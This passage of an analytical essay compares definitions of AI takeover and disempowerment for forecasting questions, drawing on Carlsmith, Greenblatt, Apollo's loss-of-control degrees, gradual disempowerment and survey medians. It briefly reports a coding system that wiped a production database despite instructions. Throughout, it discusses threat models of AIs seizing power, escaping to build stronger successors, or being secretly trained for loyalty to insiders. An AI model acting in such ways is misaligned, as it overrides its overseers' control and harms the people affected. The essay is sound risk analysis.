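Having power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on the team's training and positions, with the players' consent and for their benefit. D could be like this, although the AIs might also shape what people want. Bales doesn't classify shaping people's wants as disenfranchisement, but says it raises similar issues.

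### Greenblatt's test and the share of resources

After describing his five takeover scenarios, Greenblatt suggested testing whether AIs that don't represent human interests are in control by asking if they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Jhrosenberg called this a helpful direction and said the key thing to define carefully was AI control of resources and power.

The test requires only that the AIs could do terrible things, not that anyone dies, so it can count C as well as B. But on its own it might also include a benevolent AI that runs hospitals, power grids and weapons, so Greenblatt combined it with his condition about intended successors.

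A resolver would also struggle to apply the test. Nobody can safely find out how easily an AI could kill people by letting it try, and AIs in C might depend on human soldiers or workers for longer than their wealth suggests. The test also assumes the AIs are already in control. In F, the AIs might be able to kill anyone, but only when the rulers tell them to.

The share of the world's resources that AIs hold looks easier to measure. A question could ask when AIs will own more than half of all wealth, and C would count as a takeover once they did. But legal ownership might not show who holds power. In D, people might own everything while AIs decide how to use it, and in B the conquerors might take resources without becoming their legal owners.

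The human share can also fall without people getting poorer. If human output stayed at today's level while AIs built an economy a thousand times as large, the human share would fall to about 0.1%. Whether this is a disaster depends on whether the AIs leave people alone, and on how much we care about the other 99.9%.

### Carlsmith's disempowerment

Carlsmith builds a definition of takeover into an argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

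1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, can make and carry out plans, and understand how power over humans would help them. 
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy.
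4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

Because each premise is conditional, the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and in May 2022 he reported that it had risen above 10%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a skeptic whose answers to a series of questions based on the argument multiplied to about a hundredth of the probability they had been giving to existential catastrophe. The two end conditions were worded differently, but the skeptic thought they had the same intent. The skeptic had been "hedging up" and lowered their main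 forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%, which was still far above the product.

Carlsmith's fifth premise covers takeover itself, in which AIs leave humans out of power. The disempowerment can come from one AI or many, and the AIs don't need to cooperate fully. Carlsmith compares humans' position to that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered although no single human or institution rules the world. He also allows for a mostly peaceful route, in which AIs gain power by selling valuable goods and services.

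This definition is narrower than displacement. Disempowerment must be permanent, affect nearly everyone, and result from power-seeking that the designers didn't intend. Carlsmith says he isn't assuming that humans should always keep power, only that we want to avoid AIs we have lost control over *imposing* disempowerment on us. D therefore falls outside this definition. So does an arrangement in which misaligned AIs and humans share power, though he doubts that it would be stable. If the AIs held most of the power, a respondent could already agree with the first sentence of the displacement statement.

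The sixth premise separates the transfer of power from the judgment that it is a disaster. For that judgment, Carlsmith broadly follows Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives permanent disempowerment a 10% chance and thinks it would be a catastrophe in half of cases ends up at 5%. So does someone who gives disempowerment a 5% chance and is sure it would be a catastrophe. On a question that stopped at the fifth premise, the first person would answer 10% and the second 5%.

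Two later papers, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), list permanent disempowerment and its catastrophic nature as separate claims. The 2026 paper treats the premises as unconditional, so a forecaster can't simply multiply their probabilities. It also makes an objection that bears on the fifth premise. Even if power would help AIs achieve many of their goals, someone still has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to get it.

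### Degrees of loss of control

Policymakers more often discuss loss of control, which doesn't require AI to end up in charge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from Apollo Research, show how much official definitions differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a broad reading, that could already describe a coding system that recently wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to make changes. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the database incident.

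Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

They reached these categories by reviewing 130 works and finding 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to support an estimate of economic damage. Eight of them, including pandemics, a war and disruptions to infrastructure, fell in the bounded category, and the other four ended in extinction. The deviation category covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

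The researchers wanted to measure both severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the two axes show the same measurement. They also considered only negative outcomes and left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". This scope makes sense for planning emergency responses, but it leaves C off the scale. B is hard to place because the takeover is permanent while the economy keeps growing.

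The report notes that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", and that people may not be able to tell when it happened. This difficulty also affects the displacement question, since even a careful historian might not be able to assign a year to such a loss of control.

### Which futures the tests count

The table applies five of the tests to the example futures. Where the descriptions leave out something important, the answer depends on it.

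| Future | AI displaces humans | AIs could easily kill people | AIs hold most resources | Permanent disempowerment, as in premise five | Degree of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI kills everyone | Yes, if the AIs survive | Yes | Yes, if the AIs survive | Yes, if AIs were seeking power | Strict |
| B. Violent takeover, many survive | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if permanent | Hard to place |
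| C. Peaceful takeover by wealth | Yes, once the gap is wide enough | Probably | Yes | Only if unintended and permanent | None |
| D. Humans defer to AI advisers | Possibly | Depends on what the AIs run | Not if people keep ownership | No | None |
| E. Humans and AI merge | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, if people choose it | None |
| F. Permanent rule by a few | No | Only on the rulers' orders | No | No | None |
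| G. Collapse, then recovery | Not lastingly | Not lastingly | No | No | Bounded, if AI was out of control |
| H. Humans in charge, but miserable | No | No | No | No | Depends on the cause |

The hypothetical forecaster from the first section would give displacement a probability between 15% and 35%, depending on whether D and E count. She would give permanent disempowerment between 5% and 15%, depending on how the AIs in C gained their wealth. None of the power tests clearly counts F as a takeover.

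### Being able to take over

AI could be able to take over long before it does, or without ever doing so. Bales makes a similar distinction about domination. On one view, AIs that could control people illegitimately dominate them even if they never use this power. He thinks that sufficiently capable and numerous AIs in charge of important military and economic systems would plausibly meet that standard, so he focuses on the harder question of whether they would actively use their power.

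Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. This is close to true by definition if "capable" means that an attempt would succeed. If it means only that an attempt would have a reasonable chance of success, an AI could be capable, try and fail.

In 2025 Greenblatt used "takeover-capable AI" in the weaker sense. Roughly, an AI qualified if it would have more than a 25% chance of bringing about a takeover, assuming no other actor had access to powerful AI. Indirect routes counted, such as escaping and building a more powerful AI that then took over, or helping its developers or a US adversary seize power.

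One commenter objected that the definition depends too heavily on its assumption about other actors. If a leading AI company or a hostile country were certain that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world once it developed better systems. Its chance of taking over might exceed 25% even if its current AI were fairly weak, so takeover-capable AI might already exist under this definition.

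The commenter suggested asking when it would be catastrophic for someone to steal an AI model, or for a power-seeking AI to be out of control. For theft, the test would compare a world where developers secure their models immediately with one where thieves first take the current model and developers then secure all later ones equally well. The theft would count as catastrophic if it made an AI-assisted takeover, for example, at least twice as likely. Greenblatt said he had deliberately rejected ideas like these because he found them even harder to think about.

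The commenter also proposed a simpler fix, under which the AI itself would need a more than 25% chance of taking over, perhaps with human help, and would have to hold the power at the end. Greenblatt instead defined an AI as takeover-capable once plausible interventions within a few months on known institutions under human control are no longer enough to prevent a plausible takeover. This could happen because the AI can take over by itself, or because a group of people could use it to take over almost immediately and then resist any intervention.

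The commenter then asked what plausible intervention would stop China from having a good chance of takeover if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could develop its own supply chains and put data centers underground. Greenblatt answered that he would count delaying China as a success. He was trying to identify when even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

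This would be useful for deciding when to worry, but it is difficult to turn into a forecasting question. A resolver would have to judge which untried interventions were plausible and whether they would have worked. A threshold such as 25% also requires the resolver to estimate the chance of takeover, which is much of what the concerned and skeptic groups disagreed about.

The answer could also be yes in a world where nothing has gone wrong, because the AIs in D might be takeover-capable for centuries without ever attempting a takeover. The AIs in F would count as takeover-capable if the rulers had used them to seize power too quickly for anyone to intervene, although no AI would have taken power from the rulers.

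## Consent, intention and human rulers who use AI

AIs could be running the armies, the banks and the power grid in 2080 because they seized control by force thirty years earlier, or because voters put them in charge after watching them govern a few cities well. Every test of power gives the same result in both cases, because the AIs hold most resources, decide most of what happens and could easily kill everyone.

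A test of who holds power at one moment can't distinguish power that was given from power that was seized. Asking whether people could take the power back doesn't seem to help. The displacement question's comparison with other species already seems to exclude power that people can take back, and when they can't, people who voted to give it up are as helpless as people who were conquered. A question writer who wants to count a conquest but not a vote therefore has to ask how the power was acquired, or what people think of the result.

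Ryan Greenblatt's condition does both. It requires that the AIs in control were never meant as humanity's successors or turned out to be importantly misaligned. As an example of misalignment, he suggested a case where the group that appointed the AIs later thinks it would have been much better to have better-aligned AIs or to have kept control. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. A simpler condition to add would be whether people consented to the change.

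### Agreement

D is easy to judge by consent, because people knowingly hand over their decisions. E is also acceptable by that standard if everyone chooses to merge. C is harder to judge, because the AIs get their rights by law and their wealth by trade. People may agree to the law and to every trade without anyone asking them whether AIs should end up owning most of the world.

People can also agree because their competitors leave them little choice. Suppose two rival companies are deciding whether to let an AI run the business. If neither does, each earns $5 million a year. If both do, they undercut each other and earn $3 million each. If only one does, it earns $7 million and its rival earns $1 million. Each company earns more by handing over control, whatever its rival does ($7 million instead of $5 million, or $3 million instead of $1 million), so both hand over and end up poorer than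 if neither had. Armies face the same choice, as do workers in E who merge with AI to keep their jobs.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes this kind of process for the whole world, with people voluntarily granting AIs more and more power in a vicious cycle until AIs control the future. People consent to each step, but nobody has agreed to the outcome. A question could require that people had a realistic way to refuse, but then the resolver would have to decide how much people can stand to lose by refusing before refusal stops being realistic.

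It is also unclear who can agree on behalf of everyone. A parliament that gives AIs legal rights may speak for its citizens, but not for other countries. Later parliaments can usually repeal its laws, but that may be impossible once AIs hold most of the power. If everyone must agree, as the 2023 study required for people who become digital, one person's refusal can change the answer. A majority rule would let 51% of people give up the other 49%'s control over their future.

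Finally, AIs may have talked people into it. Bales noted in early 2025 that text from language models had become roughly as persuasive as human-written text, and that models could tailor it to individuals. Ruling out all persuasion would be too strict, because an adviser in D who never changed anyone's mind would be useless. A resolver would have to separate good arguments from manipulation, possibly relying on information from AIs to do so.

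### Intended successors and later regret

Asking about intention gives a clearer answer for C. The lawmakers presumably wanted to let AIs own property and sign contracts, and didn't mean to give them control of the world. If so, C is a takeover. But some lawmakers may have hoped that AIs would inherit the world, and the companies that built the AIs may have wanted something else, so the resolver would have to decide whose intention matters.

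Read literally, the condition counts D as a takeover once the advisers are in control, however well they serve people. People in D wanted advice, so D can happen without anyone intending the advisers as successors. The regret test can't fix this, because it applies only to AIs that somebody did intend as successors. Greenblatt surely didn't want this result, since he was describing AIs that don't represent human interests. But if a question writer copied his condition without that restriction, the hypothetical forecaster from the first section could answer 30% for takeover instead of 15%.

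For E, Greenblatt counted humanity's chosen successors as human even if they aren't biologically human, giving emulated minds and further modifications as examples. This works if people choose to become something else, but a slow merger might not include any such choice. Someone could get a memory implant at 40 and a better one at 50, and be mostly machine by 90, without ever intending to be replaced.

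The regret test is most useful when a government puts AIs in charge and that goes badly. If the AIs later starve the population to build data centers, the government would regret its choice, so the handover would count as a takeover. A consent test would miss this case because everyone agreed to the handover at the time.

The test works less well on the example futures:

- In C, there may be no group that appointed the AIs. If the lawmakers count as one, they may have become rich and have no regrets, while the people who lost their jobs have no say.
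- In D, people whom the AIs have served well would report no regret, but neither would people whom the AIs have manipulated into being content.
- In E, the people who merged are judging a change that also changed their judgment. We could ask what they would have thought beforehand, but that means guessing the opinion of someone who no longer exists in the same form.

The word "much" also matters, because almost anyone would prefer slightly better-aligned AIs. And the question needs an assessment date, since AIs could behave well for fifty years and then stop.

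### Losing influence without a hostile act

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could gradually lose their influence over the world even if no AI ever tries to seize power. In their account, the economy, culture and states serve people for two reasons. People have some explicit control over these systems, because they can vote and choose what to buy. They also have implicit control, because the systems can't run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has some reason to keep them content.

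AI could weaken both kinds of control by replacing human labor and thinking. Companies would use AI first to do work and then to make decisions, and any that held back would lose to competitors. As wages fell, human spending would matter less to what companies produce. AIs would make more of what people read and watch, and might exploit human weaknesses to hold people's attention. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this possibility but don't measure it. A state that taxed AI companies and employed AI officials and police would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes would reinforce each other, because whoever has wealth can use it to influence laws and culture.

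The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people's share of power and wealth shrinks while their lives stay comfortable, as in a mild version of C. In an absolute loss, they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to an absolute loss, in which AI displaces people from economically viable jobs until they can't afford to survive. It classes this risk as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

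Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment would be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction, and that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. Co-author David Duvenaud told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a civilization with aligned AIs could still head toward outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for growth's sake.

One skeptic in the 2023 study had a related worry that AI tools might become indispensable, which would make people less likely to regulate them or keep them out of risky settings. This was one reason the skeptic raised their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.12%.

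The displacement question would eventually count gradual disempowerment, because it applies however AI came to be in charge. Greenblatt's condition would usually count it too, since nobody intends the AIs as successors. Carlsmith's fifth premise would count it only if AIs were seeking power in ways their designers didn't intend. AIs that each do what their owner asks aren't doing that, even if together they leave humanity powerless. A death threshold would count the process only once people started dying in large numbers, and might not count it even then if the deaths were too slow or came after the deadline.

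### Replies to the gradual story

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, responded in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He liked the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint disappears if human labor becomes obsolete. But he objected that the paper seems to assume handing decisions to AI is bad. He described humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thought aligned AI could do better and even increase people's effective control. If he is right, some of what the displacement question would count as gradual disempowerment is really D.

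He also suggested that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. With an AI takeover or a human coup, it may be too late by the time the risk is obvious. A slow loss of influence gives people more time, as long as they notice it and still have enough influence to act.

Other critics thought people could ask their AIs for advice, and that wise, aligned AIs would warn them about the danger. One reply was that the warning might be useless, because the AI could say that people need to reform the government completely and then decline to help them destabilize it. Another was that an obedient AI might still offer to build its owner a more powerful successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. If each generation independently carried the same risk, the chance that all of them were aligned would fall below half after seven generations (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

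Others pointed out that ordinary people could own shares in the AI economy through index funds, or that states could tax AIs and distribute the money. Defenders of the paper replied that it would be hard to buy an index of an economy that was changing so radically. A state that no longer needed its citizens might also stop paying them, which is the problem the paper describes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios on sociological grounds for showing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, but historically people have also organized against technologies, changed their minds about them and fought over them. As AI advances, Jedlička expects some people to become attached to it and others to resist it. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't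 necessarily make the future safer, because Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict. If a war interrupted gradual disempowerment, a question about it would resolve as "no".

### Coups carried out with AI

In F, a few people rule permanently through obedient AI. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought worry about this as well as AI takeover. They argue that, until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. If AI can do all of these jobs, a leader may need only the AI's obedience.

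People could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president could order the armed forces to use AI that obeys only the president. Staff at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the models would stay loyal to those staff after the government bought the models. Or a group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup that nobody else could counter. AI could also help the new rulers stay in power. Bales describes how states could use facial recognition and inferences from online activity to enforce repressive laws and identify protesters.

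A question about AI takeover excludes F because the AIs follow human orders, even if they do all the fighting and governing. A question about disempowerment might count F, depending on the wording. F doesn't count if the test is whether humans as a species have lost control, because the rulers are human, but it does count if the test is whether nearly everyone has.

| Definition | Gradual disempowerment | F. Permanent rule by a few |
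|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse | Only if it ends in one | No |
| Over 10% dead in five years | Only if people die quickly | Depends on the rulers |
| AI displaces humans | Eventually | No |
| Greenblatt's condition | Usually | No |
| Permanent disempowerment, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise | Only if AIs seek power in unintended ways | No |
| Nearly everyone loses influence, for any reason | Yes | Yes |
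| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | If what follows is bad enough | If the rule is terrible |

Greenblatt's condition also shows why regret is a poor test for F. If dictators appointed AIs to carry on their rule after their deaths, and the AIs did exactly what the dictators wanted, the dictators would have nothing to regret. This test would not count that as a takeover, even though billions of people would bitterly regret the outcome.

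It may also be hard to tell from outside whether humans or AIs are in charge. A ruler who relies on AI for all information and enforcement could become a figurehead without knowing it, and AIs could take over through a human who appears to give the orders. Two forecasters who expect the same events could give different probabilities of AI takeover because they classify such regimes differently.

Some protections against takeover by AI could make it easier for people to seize power using AI. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought that military AI under the protection of individual states, and not well integrated with the rest of the world, might act as a firewall if another AI tried to seize power. But whoever controlled that military AI would have a powerful tool for a coup.

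### Whether human rule would be better

Some people would regard F as less bad than an AI takeover because at least humans are in charge. Davidson disputes this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He thinks future AIs will plausibly live up to human moral standards better, in expectation, than a randomly selected human would, because humans fall far short of their own standards and the models of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient, honest and selfless than people. Forethought's summary of the note adds the caveat that future models could be less nice, because they will have much more training for economically valuable tasks and relatively less training to be helpful, honest and harmless.

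A randomly selected human may not be the right comparison, because the people who seize the world won't be typical. The same applies to AIs, and this could reverse the conclusion, according to a passage on the essay's page on the forum LessWrong. Taking over is itself evidence of bad values, and while we know roughly how good and bad people can be, we are much less certain about future AIs. If AI values could vary more widely, the AIs that take over might be worse than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better than the average human.

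As an invented example, suppose we score everyone's values so that humans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs have a better average, 1, but a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that only those who score below −2 would seize the world. About 2% of humans and 16% of AIs would do so, with average scores of about −2.4 and −3.6, so an AI takeover would be worse. If AI scores varied only as much as human ones, the AIs that seized power would average about −2.3, slightly better than the humans. Whether an AI takeover would be worse than a human one therefore depends heavily on how uncertain we are about AI values, and nobody has measured the values of systems that don't exist yet.

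One commenter on the essay recalled that several people had discussed the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also complained that people were reading the title's "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation".

The comparison matters less for a question writer than it may seem, because both kinds of rule could be terrible and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe can cover either. But someone who considers human rule much better might give F little weight, while someone who agrees with Davidson might think a question about AI takeover leaves out the worse possibility.

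### Forecasts of misuse and authoritarian rule

The 2023 study asked participants to split the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 according to who intended it. Rosenberg and colleagues reported these medians and calculated the ratios before rounding.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Skeptic group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | About 18 |
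| AI intentionally causes it | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes it, but neither humans nor AI intend it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

The groups disagreed most about AI that sets out to kill everyone and least about people who use AI to do so. The concerned group thought extinction caused by AI that sets out to kill everyone was 24 times as likely as extinction through misuse. The skeptics thought misuse was slightly more likely than either of the other causes. The groups would therefore disagree much less on a question about extinction through misuse than on one about AI takeover, although both would still be thinking about human extinction.

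"Misuse" is narrow here because it requires humans to intend extinction itself. If a dictator released an AI-designed virus to kill a million people and it killed everyone, that would belong in the last row. So would some forms of gradual disempowerment, since the study's examples of unintended extinction include profit-maximizing AI systems that release enough carbon dioxide to make much of the Earth uninhabitable.

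None of the three rows covers F, where people survive. A question in the same survey comes closer, covering very low human well-being due mainly to people intentionally using AI to cause great harm, with a global surveillance dystopia as an example. A dictatorship would count only if it lowered well-being that far. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 4% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 2%. For AI lowering well-being to the same level without intentional human direction, the medians were 2.5% and 1%. Both groups gave higher medians to the human-directed version, and the skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about both.

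In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about authoritarian government. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of these ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. Forecasters who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

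Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the total to stay at about two. We can't use this to work out how much rapid progress adds to the risk, because this forecast is a central estimate and the other figure is the chance of an unusually bad outcome. Someone could expect the total to stay at two and still think there is a 25% chance of four.

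The question also doesn't require AI to cause the change, or the change to be permanent, so a country that became authoritarian for familiar reasons and recovered a decade later could still count. F might barely change the total. The total might rise only from two to three if the rulers of one large democracy used AI to dominate the world, and it might not change at all if the rulers of China did.

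## Widening the list of bad outcomes and extending the deadline

Every definition so far leaves out some future that many people would call terrible. A definition based on deaths leaves out H, and one based on whether AI holds power leaves out F. A question writer can instead list several bad outcomes and ask how likely it is that at least one will happen. The 2023 study did this in a survey that a participant had suggested, which produced the groups' 40% and 30% forecasts for the next thousand years.

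### Eleven outcomes

Participants gave probabilities for eleven possible outcomes by 2100, which the researchers intended to be mutually exclusive. "Powerful AI" had the same meaning as in the rest of the study, and participants had to assume that nothing other than AI would cause human extinction. The researchers later grouped six of the outcomes as bad.

| Outcome by 2100 | In the bad group | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
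|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | Yes | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 2. Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | Yes | 12% | 0.02% |
| 3. Powerful AI causes extinction that nobody intended | Yes | 3% | 0.01% |
| 4. Powerful AI, or people using it, cuts the population to below half its 2023 level, without extinction | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| 5. Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 out of 10 | No | 38% | 13.5% |
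| 6. Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | No | 10% | 25.5% |
| 7. Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | Yes | 2% | 4% |
| 8. Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly because of AI acting without human direction | Yes | 1% | 2.5% |
| 9. Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | No | 4% | 20.4% |
| 10. Nobody develops powerful AI | No | 12% | 10% |
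| 11. Something else | No | 4% | 1% |

Outcomes 5 to 8 also require the population to stay above half its 2023 level. The survey took its measure of well-being from the World Happiness Report, which gives each country an average life evaluation from 0 to 10. The world's score was that of the median country, which for 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at 5.684. Because each country counts once regardless of its population, the score could stay above 4 even if life became unbearable in India, China and the United States.

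The concerned group expected more extreme futures, good as well as bad. Their median probability of well-being above 8 was nearly three times the skeptics', although no country scored that high in the 2023 report. The skeptics assigned more probability to the range from 4 to 8, where the world is now. A question that listed only bad outcomes would not show this difference.

The list still has gaps. Its outcomes don't depend on who holds power, so C and D would normally fall under outcome 5 or 6. F would fall under outcome 7 if life were bad enough and powerful AI were in wide use. If the rulers kept the AI to themselves, F would instead fall under outcome 9, which is not in the bad group however badly people live. A surveillance state that relied on weaker AI would fall under outcome 10, also outside the bad group.

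The hypothetical forecaster from the first section would give the six bad outcomes a total of 10% if G halves the population and life in H scores below 4. Her answer would rise to as much as 17% if B and F also qualified. The 10% she gives to C would not count.

### Changing one thing at a time

The 40% and 30% forecasts use a longer list of bad outcomes and a later deadline than the 20% and 0.12% forecasts. But the survey also asked how likely the six bad outcomes were before 2100, so we can lengthen the list first and then extend the deadline.

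| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 | 20 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The longer list brings the groups' medians much closer as a ratio but moves them further apart in percentage points, adding about 7.5 points to the skeptics' median and 15 to the concerned group's. The skeptics' change from 0.12% to 7.6% is very informative about whether they see any serious risk this century, but the 27-point gap between the groups matters more for comparing how much harm each expects. Only the later deadline narrows the gap on both measures.

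The survey had no question about extinction alone over the next thousand years, so we can't tell whether the groups would have moved closer on that too.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the thousand-year forecasts particularly close as a ratio, because the groups gave 60% and 70% to avoiding all six outcomes, a ratio of 0.86. This ratio is a poor test of agreement. The groups gave 80% and 99.88% to avoiding an existential catastrophe by 2100, a similar ratio of 0.80, yet they clearly disagreed about the risk of one, putting it at 20% and 0.12%.

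### Powerful AI that few people use

Apart from extinction, one of the survey's largest differences between the skeptics and the concerned group was on outcome 9, in which powerful AI exists but people don't deploy it widely. The skeptics' median was 20.4%, about five times the concerned group's.

Without this option, the skeptics would have had to assign their 20.4% to other outcomes. Moving it to outcome 10 would have made them seem to doubt that anyone could build powerful AI, although the two groups gave that outcome similar chances. Moving it to outcomes 5 and 6 would have made them seem more confident than they were that the world could use powerful AI widely without disaster.

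The option also affects how dangerous each group seems to think powerful AI is. Subtracting outcomes 9 and 10 leaves about a 70% chance that powerful AI is in wide use for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. If the bad outcomes can happen only with wide use, the chance of a bad outcome given wide use is about 11% for the skeptics (7.6 out of 70) and 42% for the concerned group (35 out of 84). The ratio between the groups falls only from 4.6 to 3.8, so the skeptics' doubts about deployment explain little of the disagreement. Still, reading the 7.6% as the skeptics' estimate of the danger from widely used AI understates that danger by almost a third.

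### When the bad outcomes happen

The survey divided the thousand years into three periods.

| When one of the six bad outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics were less worried than the concerned group about this century and more worried about each later period. They gave a bad outcome a probability of about 0.12 percentage points a year in the 22nd century, slightly more than in the years before 2100, and only about 0.02 points a year over the following eight centuries. Roughly half of their total probability falls before 2200, but their median year for AI displacing humans was 2450. Many of the disasters they had in mind must therefore not have required AI to be in charge.

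If none of the six outcomes has happened by 2100, a person who held the concerned group's median view would have used up 35 of the 40 percentage points they gave to the whole period. That leaves 5 points out of 65, or about an 8% chance that one of the outcomes still happens. A person who held the skeptics' median view would have about 22 points left out of 92, or 24%, which is about three times as high.

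The concerned group probably thought the outcome would be clear by 2100. They expected powerful AI by then and thought a dangerous superintelligence could follow quickly, so if people were doing well in 2100, that would suggest the problem had been solved. The skeptics expected it to take longer to build such an AI, for it to become misaligned, and for it to kill everyone. One skeptic, under the alias James, said their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

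Another skeptic, Blake, doubted that an AI would work to a human schedule, since an effectively immortal AI could sterilize people slowly instead of killing them. A moderator speculated that an AI trying to maximize something might hurry because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year and because humans might build a rival AI. A third participant, Flint, thought such an AI should then leave Earth quickly, since nearly all the resources are elsewhere. Slow sterilization wouldn't count in the study's question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, but it would count under outcome 4, which doesn't specify how fast the population must fall.

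### Do the groups agree after all?

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) correctly opens by saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years, but it doesn't mention that very low well-being counts as one of the catastrophes. It also lists the skeptics' 30% forecast alongside the extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament, so a reader could easily attribute it to the tournament's superforecasters instead of the 11 members of the 2023 skeptic group.

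The two groups also worry about different outcomes, despite their similar totals. If we add up each group's medians for the six bad outcomes by 2100, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. Low well-being makes up 86% of the skeptics' total and 13% of the concerned group's. The survey didn't break down the later periods by outcome, so the skeptics' 30% could be mostly miserable futures, mostly mass deaths, or a mixture.

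These shares are rough, because medians don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. The medians for the eleven outcomes sum to 91.5% for the concerned group and 78% for the skeptics, rather than 100%. The concerned group's medians for the six bad outcomes sum to 23.5%, but their median was 35% when the survey asked about all six together.

The same problem affects the thousand-year totals. Suppose three people each give 10% to two of three periods and 0% to the third, and each gives 0% to a different period. The median for every period is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, although each person's total is only 20%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6% and the concerned group's to 39%, which would suggest that the groups almost agree. The reported totals, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, were calculated by subtracting the median chance of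 avoiding all six outcomes from 100%. This method is better because each participant answered that question about the whole thousand years.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The concerned group's median for the whole thousand years fell within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, so about a quarter or more of the skeptics were at least as pessimistic as the typical concerned participant. The skeptics' median fell outside the middle half of the concerned group's answers. For each of the three separate periods, neither group's median fell within the other's middle half. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that members of the same group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely.

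Missing answers make some of the medians even less reliable. The researchers misworded outcomes 5 to 8 and had to discard one skeptic's answers to them, so the skeptics' figures for low well-being come from at most ten people. Five skeptics and two concerned participants gave no usable forecast for outcome 11.

It is also unclear how reliable forecasts for the year 3000 are. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from past rates on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. The survey's last period ends a thousand years after the forecasts were made, which is forty times as far ahead as 25 years.

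### What a permanence clause does

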